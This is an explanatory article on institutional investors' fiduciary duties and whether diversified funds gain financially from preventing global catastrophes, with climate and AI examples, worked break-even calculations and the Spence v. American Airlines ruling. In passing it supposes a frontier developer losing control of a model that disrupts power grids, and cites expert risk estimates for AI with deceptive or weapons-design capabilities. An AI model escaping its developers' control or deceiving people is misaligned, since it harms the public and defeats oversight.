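# Institutional investors' duties to manage global catastrophic risks

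## Institutional investors, their legal duties and risks that diversification cannot remove

An institutional investor is an organisation that invests large sums for other people. Examples include pension funds, insurers, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds (which invest a state's savings) and the firms they hire to manage money. According to *The size and the role of institutional investors*, by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), institutional investors owned 47% of the world's listed companies by value at the end of 2025, or about $70 trillion of $150 trillion.

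Owning many companies protects a fund if one of them is badly run, but it does little against a pandemic that shuts most of them at once, a nuclear war, or AI systems that nobody can control. Whether the people who run a fund may or must act on such risks depends on the legal duties that come with managing other people's money.

### From the saver to the company

A nurse who pays into a pension every month is a beneficiary, the person the money is meant to benefit. The pension fund is the asset owner, which holds the money in trust and decides in broad terms where it goes. The fund often hires an asset manager, a firm such as BlackRock or Vanguard that buys shares in companies for a fee.

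The Thinking Ahead Institute's *Global Pension Assets Study* (2026) estimates that pension funds in 22 major markets hold $68.3 trillion in shares, bonds and other assets. The money is more concentrated among asset managers. The 20 largest managed $56 trillion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Institutional investor landscape*, and managers of all sizes held 65% of listed shares in the United States and 59% in the United Kingdom. These figures overlap because the same dollar can be counted as both the pension fund's and the manager's.

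A share normally carries a vote at the company's annual meeting, but the nurse whose pension is invested in it doesn't get that vote. The pension fund votes if it holds the shares directly, and it can keep the vote if a manager runs a separate account for it. In a pooled fund, which combines many clients' money, the manager has traditionally voted for everyone. Managers now offer some of these clients a say, as Rissman describes in *When Fiduciaries Collide*, though clients complain that they lack the staff to use it well. Take-up is modest so far. BlackRock reports that clients with $923 billion had joined its scheme by June 30, 2026, out of $3.96 trillion that could. Take-up is much lower among individual savers. Semafor's *Shareholder democracy enters its Disney-princess-BuzzFeed-quiz era* reports that 82,000 of the 10 million eligible Vanguard investors chose to control their votes in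 2024. A few managers therefore still decide how to vote a very large number of shares bought with other people's money.

At some companies even that block can't win, because unequal voting shares give founders disproportionate power. A founder who owns 12% of the shares, each with ten votes, can outvote all the other shareholders combined if their shares carry one vote each. Such structures are spreading, and the proportion of jurisdictions that ban them fell from 40% in 2020 to 27% in 2024, according to *How Are Shareholder Rights Evolving*.

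### Loyalty and prudence

Someone who manages another person's money owes that person a fiduciary duty, which has two main parts. Loyalty means acting only in the beneficiary's interest, not in the manager's own. Prudence means doing the job with the care and skill it needs. The details differ between countries, but American workplace pensions provide clear examples of breaches of each duty.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Meeting Your Fiduciary Responsibilities*, a guide for employers, rules out any personal payment to a fiduciary from a party doing business with the plan if the payment relates to that business. For example, if a trustee hires a firm to keep a pension plan's records and the firm then pays for the trustee's holiday, the trustee has breached the duty of loyalty, even if the firm keeps good records.

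*Tibble v. Edison Int'l* (2015) is a US case about the duty of prudence. The energy company Edison ran a retirement plan in which employees chose from a menu of funds. Some were retail versions that cost more than materially identical institutional versions. Employees sued, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that trustees must keep monitoring investments after choosing them and remove imprudent ones (summarised by the legal publisher Justia). Two years later, a federal court in California reaffirmed its earlier finding that the plan's fiduciaries had breached their duty by offering the more expensive versions (BenefitsPRO, 2017).

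Fiduciaries can breach their duty without stealing, as that case shows, but a fund does not breach its duty merely by losing money. Under the Department of Labor's guide, prudence depends on the process, which includes comparing the options, writing down the reasons and checking up on the managers. Fiduciaries who fail in their duty may have to repay the losses personally, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fiduciary Responsibilities*. This liability probably explains much of their caution.

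For anyone worried about catastrophes, loyalty is the harder part. A trustee who spends members' money on making the world safer, out of personal conviction, is using it for something other than their pensions. De Oliveira, De La Cruz and Tank (2026), in *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship*, summarise the usual position: an institution can't pursue sustainability goals at the expense of returns unless its clients have clearly told it to. Preventing pandemics would presumably fall under the same rule. That leaves two ways through. The trustee can get a mandate from the people whose money it is, or can argue that the catastrophe threatens the money itself. Most of the literature on investors and catastrophe takes the second way, and how far it gets depends on national law. (Some sovereign wealth funds have no fiduciary duty as such. Hawley (2011), in *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism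 Perspective on Business Ethics*, observes that their mandates work much like one.)

### What an investor can do

Stewardship means using an investor's rights and influence. It usually starts with a private letter or meeting. If that fails, the investor can file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. In the United States these resolutions are usually not binding, so a board may ignore even a majority vote, and few resolutions win one. In 2024 data on large companies in thirteen jurisdictions, de Oliveira and colleagues found that shareholder proposals were rare and more likely than management's to fail or never come to a vote.

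Rissman, who wants pension funds to press harder, lists stronger steps: voting against executives' pay, campaigning against the re-election of directors, and finally nominating rival candidates for the board. Rival candidates can win even if the investor who nominates them owns very little of the company. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 owned less than 0.02% of Exxon Mobil but won three board seats because large index and pension funds backed its candidates. A campaign that only opposes sitting directors is weaker, because a director who fails to win a majority may have to offer to resign, but the board can decline the offer.

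Investors can also lobby governments, which makes sense for dangers that no single company controls. Rissman expects pension funds to hesitate, though, because they would bear the cost without knowing whether the lobbying would succeed.

A fund can also exclude certain companies, which means not holding them at all, or divest, which means selling what it already holds. Campaigners ask for this most loudly, but its direct financial effect is smaller than it looks, because another investor buys the shares and no money leaves the company. In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) accept that campaigns against tobacco, gambling and arms did negligible financial damage, and hope instead to have an effect through stigma and the regulation that may follow it. New money is different, because a company that issues bonds or new shares needs someone to buy them. *Universal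 Ownership in Practice* (2020) therefore advises asset owners to focus on new capital, forceful stewardship and public policy rather than on picking among shares that already trade.

Many funds cannot divest from a single company because they track an index, a published list of companies whose shares they hold in set proportions. According to the OECD, index funds held 57% of the money in equity funds worldwide in 2025, up from 21% in 2008. Unless their managers choose another index, they can influence a company only by voting their shares and talking to its management.

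### What diversification leaves behind

If a fund spreads $1 billion equally over 500 companies and one of them turns out to be a fraud and collapses, the fund loses $2 million, or 0.2% of its money. Its value could change by more than that in an ordinary week on the stock market. If a pandemic closes borders and cuts the value of the average company by 30%, the fund loses $300 million. Spreading the same money over 5,000 companies would reduce the loss from the fraud to $200,000, but the loss from the pandemic would still be $300 million.

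The same thing in symbols: let each company's yearly return vary for two unrelated reasons, its own affairs (with a standard deviation, a measure of the typical swing, of 30 percentage points) and the state of the whole economy (15 points). With equal holdings in *n* companies, the standard deviation of the portfolio is

√(15² + 30²/*n*).

That is about 33.5 points for one company and 15.3 for a hundred. Adding more companies barely reduces it further, because diversification cannot remove the 15 points. These numbers are invented, and real crises can be worse than the formula suggests. Rissman points to contagion, in which frightened investors sell safe assets to raise cash, causing holdings that normally move separately to fall together.

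The part that stays is system-level risk: risk that hits most of the economy at once. (Writers on finance use both "systemic" and "systematic" in this area, with meanings that overlap and sometimes clash. "System-level" avoids having to choose.)

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a worldwide scale. Kemp and colleagues set a high threshold, covering events that range from the death of 10–25% of the world's population to human extinction. An existential risk is a risk of extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Cremer and Kemp dispute the second part of that definition, arguing that measuring existential risk by the value lost ties the whole field to one group's idea of what is valuable.

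The three categories roughly nest. Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks, and it is hard to think of a global catastrophe that would not also be a system-level risk for investors. But a system-level risk need not be a global catastrophe. The 2008 financial crisis hit portfolios everywhere and came nowhere near killing a tenth of humanity. Covid-19, which *Universal Ownership and the Polycrisis* (Quigley, 2023) treats as a lesson in system-level risk for long-term investors, also fell far below that threshold. Investors therefore have market data on the milder events but none on the worst.

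### Universal owners

A fund that can't avoid a disaster by owning something else might try to make the disaster less likely. This is roughly the idea behind the universal owner, an investor so large and diversified that it owns a slice of the whole economy. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) notes that people usually credit the idea to Robert Monks and Nell Minow, who published it in 1996. James Hawley and Andrew Williams then developed it, starting from a change in who owned American business. *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams, 1997) reported that by the 1990s pension funds, mutual funds and other fiduciaries held over half the shares of the 1,000 largest US corporations. Their later book, *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism*, argued that such institutions have to consider how one company affects all the others they own.

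Diversified investors bear many of the costs known as externalities, which a company's activity puts on others and which don't appear in its own accounts. Suppose a factory saves $10 million by polluting a river, and the pollution costs companies downstream $50 million. An investor who owns only the factory gains, but a fund that owns 1% of the factory and 1% of every company downstream gains $100,000 and loses $500,000. The fund would be $400,000 better off if the factory stopped polluting.

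The factory's directors may disagree. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, which Rissman discusses, a Delaware court ruled that directors owe their duty to the long-term value of their own company's shares, not to any particular shareholder's wider portfolio. So the trustee who demands the change and the board that refuses it could both be doing what their duties require.

Hawley and Williams focused on the economy's general efficiency. Ellen Quigley, at the University of Cambridge, made catastrophe the central concern. Her *Universal Ownership in the Anthropocene* (2019) argues that owners should consider "fat-tail" events, which are extreme outcomes that occur more often than a bell curve would predict. When such events are possible, a few terrible years can account for much of the expected loss, and a fund that plans around typical years will fail to account for it.

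Quigley also excluded asset managers from the category of universal owners. She calls the big index firms "universal managers" and argues that their incentives run against their clients' interest in preventing catastrophe. A simple fee calculation supports part of her argument. Suppose a manager holds 7% of a company for its clients, charges them 0.05% a year, and through its work raises the company's value by $1 billion. The clients gain $70 million, but the manager collects only an extra $35,000 a year, less than the cost of an analyst. This shows that the manager has little incentive to act, which is a weaker claim than Quigley's, and a market collapse would reduce the manager's fees too. The OECD reports that Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund tried to strengthen this incentive by paying some of its index managers extra to engage with companies. Some of those companies' environmental,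 social and governance scores improved. This suggests that managers respond to what clients pay for, although higher scores don't necessarily mean better outcomes.

Kemp and colleagues, including Quigley, extend the argument to nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI, but only for investors who actually own a bit of everything. It is disputed whether even these investors would gain financially by acting. Gosling accepts the idea in principle but has serious doubts about it in practice.

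### Two ways to lose money from AI

"AI risk" can refer to two very different risks. The first is that AI companies' shares fall because their profits disappoint. If the $1 billion fund in the earlier example has $150 million in these companies and their shares halve, it loses $75 million. It could have avoided most of that loss by selling in time and buying something else, though a fall on this scale might well lower other share prices too.

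In the second case, the technology causes the damage. Perhaps an AI system helps someone make a pathogen, or a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models) loses control of a model and power grids and payment systems fail across several continents. The average company loses 30% of its value, and the fund also loses 30%, about $300 million, even if it had sold all its AI shares the year before.

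Kemp and colleagues suggest that AI companies could be in a bubble of underpriced risk, and that an investor might get out before governments step in. In the same chapter, they say that even clever stock-picking cannot avoid a catastrophe that affects the whole planet. Selling AI shares therefore protects an investor against the bubble but not against such a catastrophe. It may also leave the investor less able to help prevent one, since the votes go to whoever buys the shares.

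The two risks can even move in opposite directions. A developer that releases powerful systems quickly, with little testing, may earn a fund high returns for years, and during that time its share price would not reflect the danger to everything else the fund owns.

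## Whether a diversified investor gains financially from preventing catastrophe

The reasoning about the polluting factory also applies to an AI developer that could delay a new model six months for extra testing. The developer's shareholders would bear the cost of lost sales, while most of the benefit of reducing the risk of disaster would go to other companies, such as banks, shops and power suppliers. A founder with nearly all their wealth in the developer would mainly bear the cost. A pension fund with shares in all of these companies should want the delay whenever its holdings as a whole would gain more from the lower risk than they would lose from the missed sales.

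The fund wouldn't bear the cost of a precaution alone, because all shareholders would share any loss in the developer's value in proportion to their holdings. This avoids much of the free-riding problem with proposals for investors to pay for prevention directly.

Critics mostly accept the logic that a diversified investor could gain financially from preventing catastrophe, but they doubt that the gains would exceed the costs, and that the people able to act would notice if they did.

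### The case from climate change

Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, makes the best-known version of this argument in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), using the fossil fuel industry instead of a factory. In a review of a later lecture by Condon, the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI, 2025) explains that a large investor has a reason to push for lower emissions across the industry, even if some of the companies it owns shares in earn less.

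Condon illustrates this with ExxonMobil, whose products account for about 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In the example, which Gordon (2022) recounts in *Systematic Stewardship*, shareholders force the company to cut production massively, and its market value drops sharply. Condon then uses a model by the economist William Nordhaus, which links emissions to the world's economic output, to estimate the gain to the rest of a diversified investor's portfolio, and finds that this gain exceeds the loss on ExxonMobil.

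Gordon acknowledges that other producers, including state-owned ones, may pump the oil that ExxonMobil leaves in the ground. The investor would then lose money on ExxonMobil and gain little or nothing elsewhere. This problem matters at least as much for AI, where rivals may keep going at full speed if one developer slows down.

However, the example may understate what the investor gains, depending on the choice of model. In the lecture that ECGI reviews, Condon criticised Nordhaus's model because it assumes that damage rises with the square of the temperature increase and leaves out tipping points such as the collapse of ice sheets. If that criticism is right, the investor gains more than the example shows. But Condon also gave figures that cast doubt on whether investors will solve the problem. One estimate puts BlackRock's financial exposure to climate losses at about $8.2 billion, while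 the harm that its investments do to the world could exceed $900 billion, so less than 1% of the harm falls on its portfolio.

Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, argues more narrowly that index funds shouldn't spend much effort on making individual companies better run. If Burger King improves its restaurants, it will mostly take customers from McDonald's, so a fund that owns both gains little. Gordon thinks stewardship is worth the effort where it reduces risks that diversification doesn't remove, such as climate change, financial instability and, more tentatively, social instability. This implies that if an activist shareholder presses a very large bank to take more risk for higher returns, an index fund may do better to side with the bank's management, because the bank's failure could reduce the value of everything else the fund owns.

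Condon's example is about a higher average return, while Gordon's argument is about smaller swings in returns. Most savers would prefer a certain 5% to a coin toss between a gain of 25% and a loss of 15%, even though both average 5%. So an investor might reasonably give up a little average return to make a market-wide collapse less likely.

Shares return more than government bonds partly because they are riskier, so if the whole market became safer, future returns should fall. The benefit would come as a one-off rise in share prices, which would help people who already own shares. A 25-year-old who will be buying shares for the next forty years would pay more for a safer investment.

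For this argument, a frontier AI developer is probably more like a bank than an oil company. Gordon concedes that no single oil company can decisively affect the climate, whereas the failure of one bank, Lehman Brothers, affected the whole market. If the danger is that one developer loses control of one model, that developer's precautions meaningfully reduce the risk, and an investor can identify which company poses it.

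### A break-even calculation

Suppose a $100 billion fund holds $1 billion in an AI developer and $99 billion in other assets. A precaution would cost the developer 10% of its value, so the fund would lose $0.1 billion. A catastrophe would halve the value of the other assets, a loss of $49.5 billion. The developer's shares would presumably fall too, but they are too small a part of the fund to matter here. The fund gains in expectation if the precaution lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.1/49.5, or about 0.2 percentage points.

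In general, the reduction in probability that the precaution has to achieve is

*w* × *c* / [(1 − *w*) × *L* × (1 − *u*)],

where *w* is the share of the fund in the developer (here 0.01), *c* is the fraction of the developer's value that the precaution costs (0.1), *L* is the fraction of the other holdings that the catastrophe would destroy (0.5), and *u* is the fraction of the precaution's effect that rivals undo by taking more risks themselves (zero so far).

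| Case | Cost to the fund | Loss to the fund in the catastrophe | Reduction needed, before rivals respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer acts, rivals don't respond | $0.1 billion | $49.5 billion | 0.2 points |
| One developer acts, rivals undo 90% of the effect | $0.1 billion | $49.5 billion | 2 points |
| All AI companies act, and they make up 15% of the fund | $1.5 billion | $42.5 billion | 3.5 points |
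| One developer acts, and the catastrophe is extinction | $0.1 billion | $99 billion | 0.1 points |

Rivals' response changes the answer more than any other factor in the table. A precaution that would cut the risk by 1 point seems well worth its cost if the developer's competitors carry on as before, but not if they rush to take its customers. Getting every AI company to act avoids that problem but costs the fund fifteen times as much, because it holds shares in all of them. This might still be the better deal, since an industry-wide precaution should also reduce the risk by much more.

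All these numbers are invented, and the cost is as uncertain as the benefit. A precaution that customers value might cost the developer nothing. But the calculation does show that a small reduction in a large risk is enough for a broadly diversified fund to gain financially.

### A portfolio cannot lose more than everything

In the last row of the table, the threshold falls surprisingly little, from 0.2 points for a crash that halves share prices to 0.1 for human extinction. The fund had $99 billion to lose, so extinction can cost it only twice as much as the crash.

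To see what this calculation leaves out, suppose the developer is worth $100 billion, so that the fund owns 1% of it and the precaution costs its shareholders $10 billion in total. A fund that strictly followed the arithmetic would reject the precaution if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points. With about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would save 7.2 million lives in expectation, at a cost of roughly $1,400 each. Governments in rich countries routinely spend far more than that to save a life, and the figure excludes everyone who would have been born later.

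The financial argument therefore vastly understates the harm of extinction. It can still lead to the right action when the precaution is cheap, but an investor who relies on it has no reason to treat extinction as more than about twice as bad as a very severe crash.

Diversified investors have even less financial reason to prevent disasters that kill many people without hurting large companies. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people and 15% of its economic output, but they supply only 8% of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds (Tallarita 2023, *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*). Many people there work on small farms or in tiny businesses that no stock index includes. A pandemic confined to those regions could kill tens of millions while a U.S. index fund earned ordinary returns.

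Gordon makes the related point that savers have interests apart from their portfolios. A pension scheme member would surely pay something to avoid dying in a pandemic, beyond what they would pay to protect their pension. The fund's returns don't reflect that interest.

### Companies out of reach and funds at odds

Tallarita mainly asks whether index funds would act on climate change even where the market as a whole stands to gain. Many of the companies that matter are beyond the funds' influence. Listed companies produced only just over a quarter of US economic output in 2019. Tallarita also examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a very broad global index. Companies in which insiders own more than a fifth of the shares make up 61% of the group's market value, and 94% outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Such an owner often has a large fortune tied up in the company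 and, like the founder of the AI developer, has little reason to give up part of it to benefit other people's portfolios.

Funds run by the same manager can also have conflicting financial interests. Tallarita imagined a cut in emissions that takes $1 trillion off the value of oil companies and adds $1.2 trillion to the value of all other companies. He calculated the effect on the twenty BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street index funds with the largest stakes in Exxon Mobil. Someone who owned the whole market would gain. State Street's main S&P 500 fund, with $411.5 billion, would gain $2.6 billion, but its $25.3 billion energy fund would lose $4.2 billion, leaving State Street's funds as a group worse off. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. When Tallarita supposed that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the funds lost money.

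The manager owes a duty to each fund's investors separately, so it can't make the energy fund's investors pay for gains in the S&P 500 fund. In principle it should vote the two funds' shares in opposite directions, but Tallarita points out that one central office usually decides how all of a manager's funds vote.

The same disagreement would arise over AI. For a fund that holds only AI developers, the precaution from the worked example would cost 10% of its value, and the catastrophe would take half. The fund should support the precaution only if it lowers the risk by at least 20 percentage points, a hundred times the threshold for the diversified fund. Unlike the energy fund in Tallarita's simulation, the AI fund would lose from the catastrophe, but not enough to change its vote.

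Gordon replies that managers already put the portfolio ahead of the individual company. For instance, large investors oppose boards whose directors come up for election in different years at every company, although some companies would surely do better with them. In a response to critics, also called *Systematic Stewardship*, Gordon (2023) adds that focusing only on the single company ignores how far law and practice have already moved, but admits that present institutions and politics limit what managers can do. Gordon makes a convincing case that a manager may accept a loss at one company for the good of a fund, but this doesn't settle what the manager should do when one fund loses so that another can gain.

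### Distant losses

A dollar today can earn a return, so investors value a future dollar at less. The discount rate is the percentage by which they reduce its value for each year of waiting. Over long periods, small differences in the rate greatly change how much a future dollar is worth today.

Tallarita considers an index fund that owns 1% of the economy and a climate measure that would prevent $1 trillion of damage in 2100. At a discount rate of 2% to 3%, which most experts consider right for society's decisions about climate, the fund should be willing to pay between $1 billion and roughly $2 billion for the measure in 2023. At 7%, the average return on shares, it should be willing to pay $55 million, or at most $2 million if the damage would occur in 2150. Tallarita admits that nobody knows exactly how the stock market discounts climate damage, but thinks the higher rate is more plausible.

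The objection has less force against AI risk if the danger is near. A delay of five years at 7% raises the 0.2-point threshold in the worked example only to about 0.28 points. Besides, Tallarita's example concerns a fixed amount of damage, while a catastrophe that halves share prices takes half of whatever the fund has grown into. If $99 billion earns 7% a year for twenty years, it becomes about $383 billion. Half of that, discounted back at 7%, is $49.5 billion, the same loss as before. (This holds only for a fund that reinvests everything. One that pays out pensions along the way has less left to lose.)

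Discounting seriously weakens the case for preventing slow damage over a century, but it has much less effect on the case for preventing a collapse within the working life of today's pension savers.

### Managers' fees

The earlier fee calculation suggested that managers have little reason to pay for stewardship. But Gordon argues that fees do align managers' interests with their clients', because fees rise with the portfolio's value and a sudden crash would frighten clients into withdrawing their money.

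In the worked example, the fee alone doesn't support this claim. If the precaution cut the risk by 1 percentage point, the fund's expected net gain would be $395 million, but a manager that charges 0.05% would collect only an extra $197,500 a year.

Losing the client would cost the manager about 250 times as much, since the whole $100 billion account brings in $50 million a year. The Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA, 2025) reports that European pension funds have begun to withdraw money from managers that don't take system-level risks seriously. The threat of losing clients looks like a much stronger incentive than the fee itself, but Gosling describes its limits in a survey of the critics. A manager that acts to please its clients won't move far ahead of them, or of governments, for fear of a backlash. It may also find that looking responsible attracts as much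 money as being effective.

For this reason Gosling thinks the theory applies to asset owners, and to managers mainly through the instructions owners give them. If pension funds don't ask for work on catastrophic risk, fees alone are unlikely to motivate managers to do it.

### What an asset owner would have to show

Gosling proposes two tests for an asset owner that wants to act on these grounds. The owner needs a credible, evidence-based account of how reducing the risk would improve risk-adjusted returns on the whole portfolio. It also needs evidence that investors can reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs and risks.

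He applies them to the goal that most climate-minded investors have adopted, which is to limit warming to 1.5°C. The research supports strong action up to a point. In the studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change compared, holding warming below 2°C instead of letting it reach 3°C makes the world economy 2% to 13% larger in 2100. Going further, from 2°C to 1.5°C, adds a median of only about 2%. Some newer models find larger damages, and some economists think that the best outcome for growth is warming of 3°C or more. Gosling concludes that a trustee could reasonably doubt whether the 1.5°C goal would maximise returns. On the second test he is more negative still, and finds that investors have very little power over the climate. (The record of their pressure on oil companies is the subject of a later section.)

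Gosling still thinks an asset owner can adopt a climate goal in good faith, because runaway warming would be so damaging. He suggests choosing a modest goal and pursuing it by talking to companies and governments, with perhaps 5% of the portfolio or less in investments meant to reduce the risk.

AI catastrophe meets part of the first test more easily than the 1.5°C goal does, because it takes no economic model to show that losing control of the power grid would hurt a portfolio. It is harder to show that a particular precaution lowers the probability of this by a fifth of a percentage point, and that shareholders can get a developer to take it when its rivals won't. Practitioners struggle to make this kind of case even for better-studied risks. One told Sustainable Investor, in *A New System for Stewardship*, that many pension funds are stuck because "I can't easily put numbers on the page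 to prove it."

### How probable experts think a catastrophe is

The most detailed recent numbers come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports their late 2025 survey of 272 experts, which used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts judged 24 kinds of risk from AI for the five years to late 2030, both for a world in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and for one in which they adopt pragmatic precautions.

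The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome under business as usual. Among the published estimates for the most severe risks, the highest was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The estimate for competition between developers or states, which could lead them to release unsafe systems, was 16.6%. This is a problem for the worked example, because the same competition would undo a single developer's precaution.

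These percentages can't be compared directly with the much smaller threshold of 0.2 points, because Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A loss of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of the roughly $150 trillion value of the world's listed companies. If it fell entirely on those companies, a $100 billion fund that owned a slice of all of them would lose about $67 million, rather than $49.5 billion. An event that killed a million people wouldn't necessarily halve share prices either.

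The study has other limits, several of which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The percentages are averages of what the panel believed and have no track record. Experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The categories overlap, so adding up the percentages would count some disasters twice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen could belong in two categories. People who volunteer for three rounds of questions about AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues.

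For an investor, the difference between the two scenarios is more useful than the level of risk in either. The panel put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities above 10% even with precautions in place, so it expected precautions to lower the risk by less than 11.5 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but it assumes that all developers take precautions. One developer acting alone would achieve only part of it, and how much is unknown.

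Estimates of extinction risk are much lower. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Ignoring the delay, the precaution in the worked example would still pay for itself if it removed a thirtieth of that risk. If rivals undid 90% of its effect, it would have to be strong enough to remove a third of the risk without their response, which is a lot to expect from one company.

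### Whether market prices reflect the danger

It is hard to tell whether share prices reflect the risk of an AI catastrophe. If they did, a precaution that reduced the risk would raise prices straight away, and the fund could see what it had gained.

Prices seem to reflect some risk of disasters in general. Gordon cites economists who argue that fear of rare disasters partly explains why shares have returned so much more than US Treasury bills, though how much it explains is disputed. The evidence that prices reflect particular dangers is more mixed. Tallarita cites research showing that houses at risk from rising seas sell for less than similar houses elsewhere, but also two studies in which the effect of climate risk on house prices depends on whether local residents believe in climate change. He also cites a survey in which most investment managers thought that the stock market underestimates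 climate risk.

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect AI to transform the world soon, whether the result is good or bad. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that investors overall were not expecting either outcome in the next thirty years.

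A textbook formula shows how much this can reveal. The real interest rate is approximately

*r* = *ρ* + *γg* + *δ*,

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *γ* is how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal as people get richer, and *δ* is the yearly probability that everyone dies. If traders thought there was a 4% chance of extinction every year, real rates should be about 4 points higher than otherwise, and somebody would notice. But a 3% chance spread over 75 years is about 0.04% a year. It would add 0.04 points to interest rates, which would disappear among the effects of inflation forecasts and government borrowing.

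A disaster that people expect to survive has the opposite effect on interest rates. Someone who fears being poor in ten years has reason to save more, which pushes rates down. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that traders in 2023 didn't expect imminent extinction or explosive economic growth, but weak evidence about a small chance of extinction or a crash that halves the value of a pension fund.

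Investors are also less able to correct the market's pricing of extinction risk than of ordinary risks. An investor who thinks the market underrates a company's debts can bet against its shares and profit if it fails, but nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that humanity will end. An investor who thinks the market underrates extinction risk can at most borrow money and spend it beforehand, and lenders limit how much anyone can borrow.

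Tallarita notes that if markets underprice climate risk, index funds have even less reason to reduce it, and the same would hold for AI risk. An AI developer's shares might fall the day it announced a precaution, while the fund's other shares did not move. A fund that holds its shares for decades could still be better off on average. But its trustees would have to use an estimate that many experts dispute to justify a loss that any member could look up.

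## The American Airlines case and United States retirement law

A trustee who accepts a loss at one company to protect the rest of a fund may have to defend that choice in court. The closest thing to a test in the United States so far is *Spence v. American Airlines*, a lawsuit about climate votes at oil companies. A pilot won by arguing that the people who ran the airline's retirement plan had let their asset manager pursue non-financial aims.

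### What ERISA asks of a fiduciary

The case falls under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), as did the Edison case about overpriced funds. ERISA covers private-sector pension plans, and the people who choose a plan's investments are fiduciaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026). American's plan is a 401(k), in which each worker has an account and picks funds from a menu.

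ERISA imposes duties of prudence and loyalty, and the duty of loyalty is stricter. The lawyers Martin, Amert and colleagues explain in *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026) that fiduciaries must act solely in the interest of the plan's members, for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and covering the plan's costs. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer* (2014), the Supreme Court held that "benefits" here means financial benefits.

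If a pandemic killed some plan members and halved the value of everyone's account, an ERISA fiduciary could apparently count only the damage to the accounts.

### The plan and BlackRock's votes

Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued in 2023 on behalf of the members of the airline's two 401(k) plans, which the court treated as one. The plans had about 117,000 members in 2022 and held about $26 billion at the end of 2021, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025). BlackRock managed about $11 billion of this, including all the index funds. A committee of American's executives chose the investment managers and, like most such committees, left shareholder voting to them.

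Spence objected to how BlackRock used those votes. In 2017 BlackRock began to support climate proposals at fossil fuel companies, including one for a climate stress test at Exxon Mobil. In 2020 it opposed some of Exxon's directors because it thought they had done too little about climate risk. The next year it backed the hedge fund Engine No. 1's rival candidates for Exxon's board. The court found that none of the three who won would have been elected without BlackRock's 283 million shares. Exxon's share price fell after the vote but quickly recovered.

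The law firm Steptoe points out that BlackRock's climate aims can't have affected which shares the plan owned, because BlackRock's funds followed an index. So if those aims cost the members money, they probably did so through BlackRock's votes and its pressure on companies.

### Disloyal but prudent

Judge Reed O'Connor heard the case without a jury and ruled in January 2025. American won on prudence because O'Connor compared its committee with those of other plans and found that it did at least as much. The committee met every quarter and relied on the consultant Aon, which had more than 600 people researching investment managers. Nobody at the trial could name a private plan that had dropped BlackRock over the Exxon vote or taken away its authority to vote the plan's shares.

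O'Connor clearly disliked this result. He called the retirement industry "incestuous" and accused its most powerful firms of rigging the standard, but he thought the law left him no choice.

Loyalty depends on why the fiduciaries acted as they did, not on what other plans do, and here the facts were bad for American. BlackRock owned more than 5% of the airline's shares and about $400 million of its debt. One employee both handled the airline's relationship with BlackRock and oversaw the plan's managers from day to day. BlackRock was supposed to confirm each quarter that it had followed its voting guidelines. It repeatedly failed to do so, and the employee falsely testified that the confirmations had arrived. The treasurer, who sat on the committee, testified that the airline might find it harder to borrow from BlackRock if it didn't appear to comply with environmental, social and governance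 (ESG) disclosure requirements. The committee did not discuss BlackRock's votes at a meeting until after Spence sued.

O'Connor could have ruled much more narrowly, on the ground that an executive who wants a loan from BlackRock shouldn't also supervise BlackRock on the workers' behalf, whatever its views on climate. But he also concluded that BlackRock's climate activism wasn't in the members' financial interest. He wrote that it made no economic sense for a shareholder to push Exxon to undermine its own profits, just as it would make no sense to push Microsoft to sell less software.

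That is true for someone who owns only Exxon, but American's plan held index funds that owned shares in thousands of companies. O'Connor never asked whether climate change might hurt the other companies, so he did not decide the question that Condon's ExxonMobil example addresses.

### No damages, and no sign of an appeal

O'Connor postponed his decision on damages. In his *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that September, he awarded none, finding that Spence hadn't proved that the breach caused the plan any loss.

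The judge issued a permanent injunction. American may not permit votes or other stewardship on the plan's behalf that serve non-financial ends. It must add at least two independent members to the committee for five years. Each year the committee must certify to plan members that it and the plan's managers vote only to maximise the long-term financial returns of members' investments, and pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance". The last requirement would be an obstacle to stewardship aimed at preventing a catastrophe.

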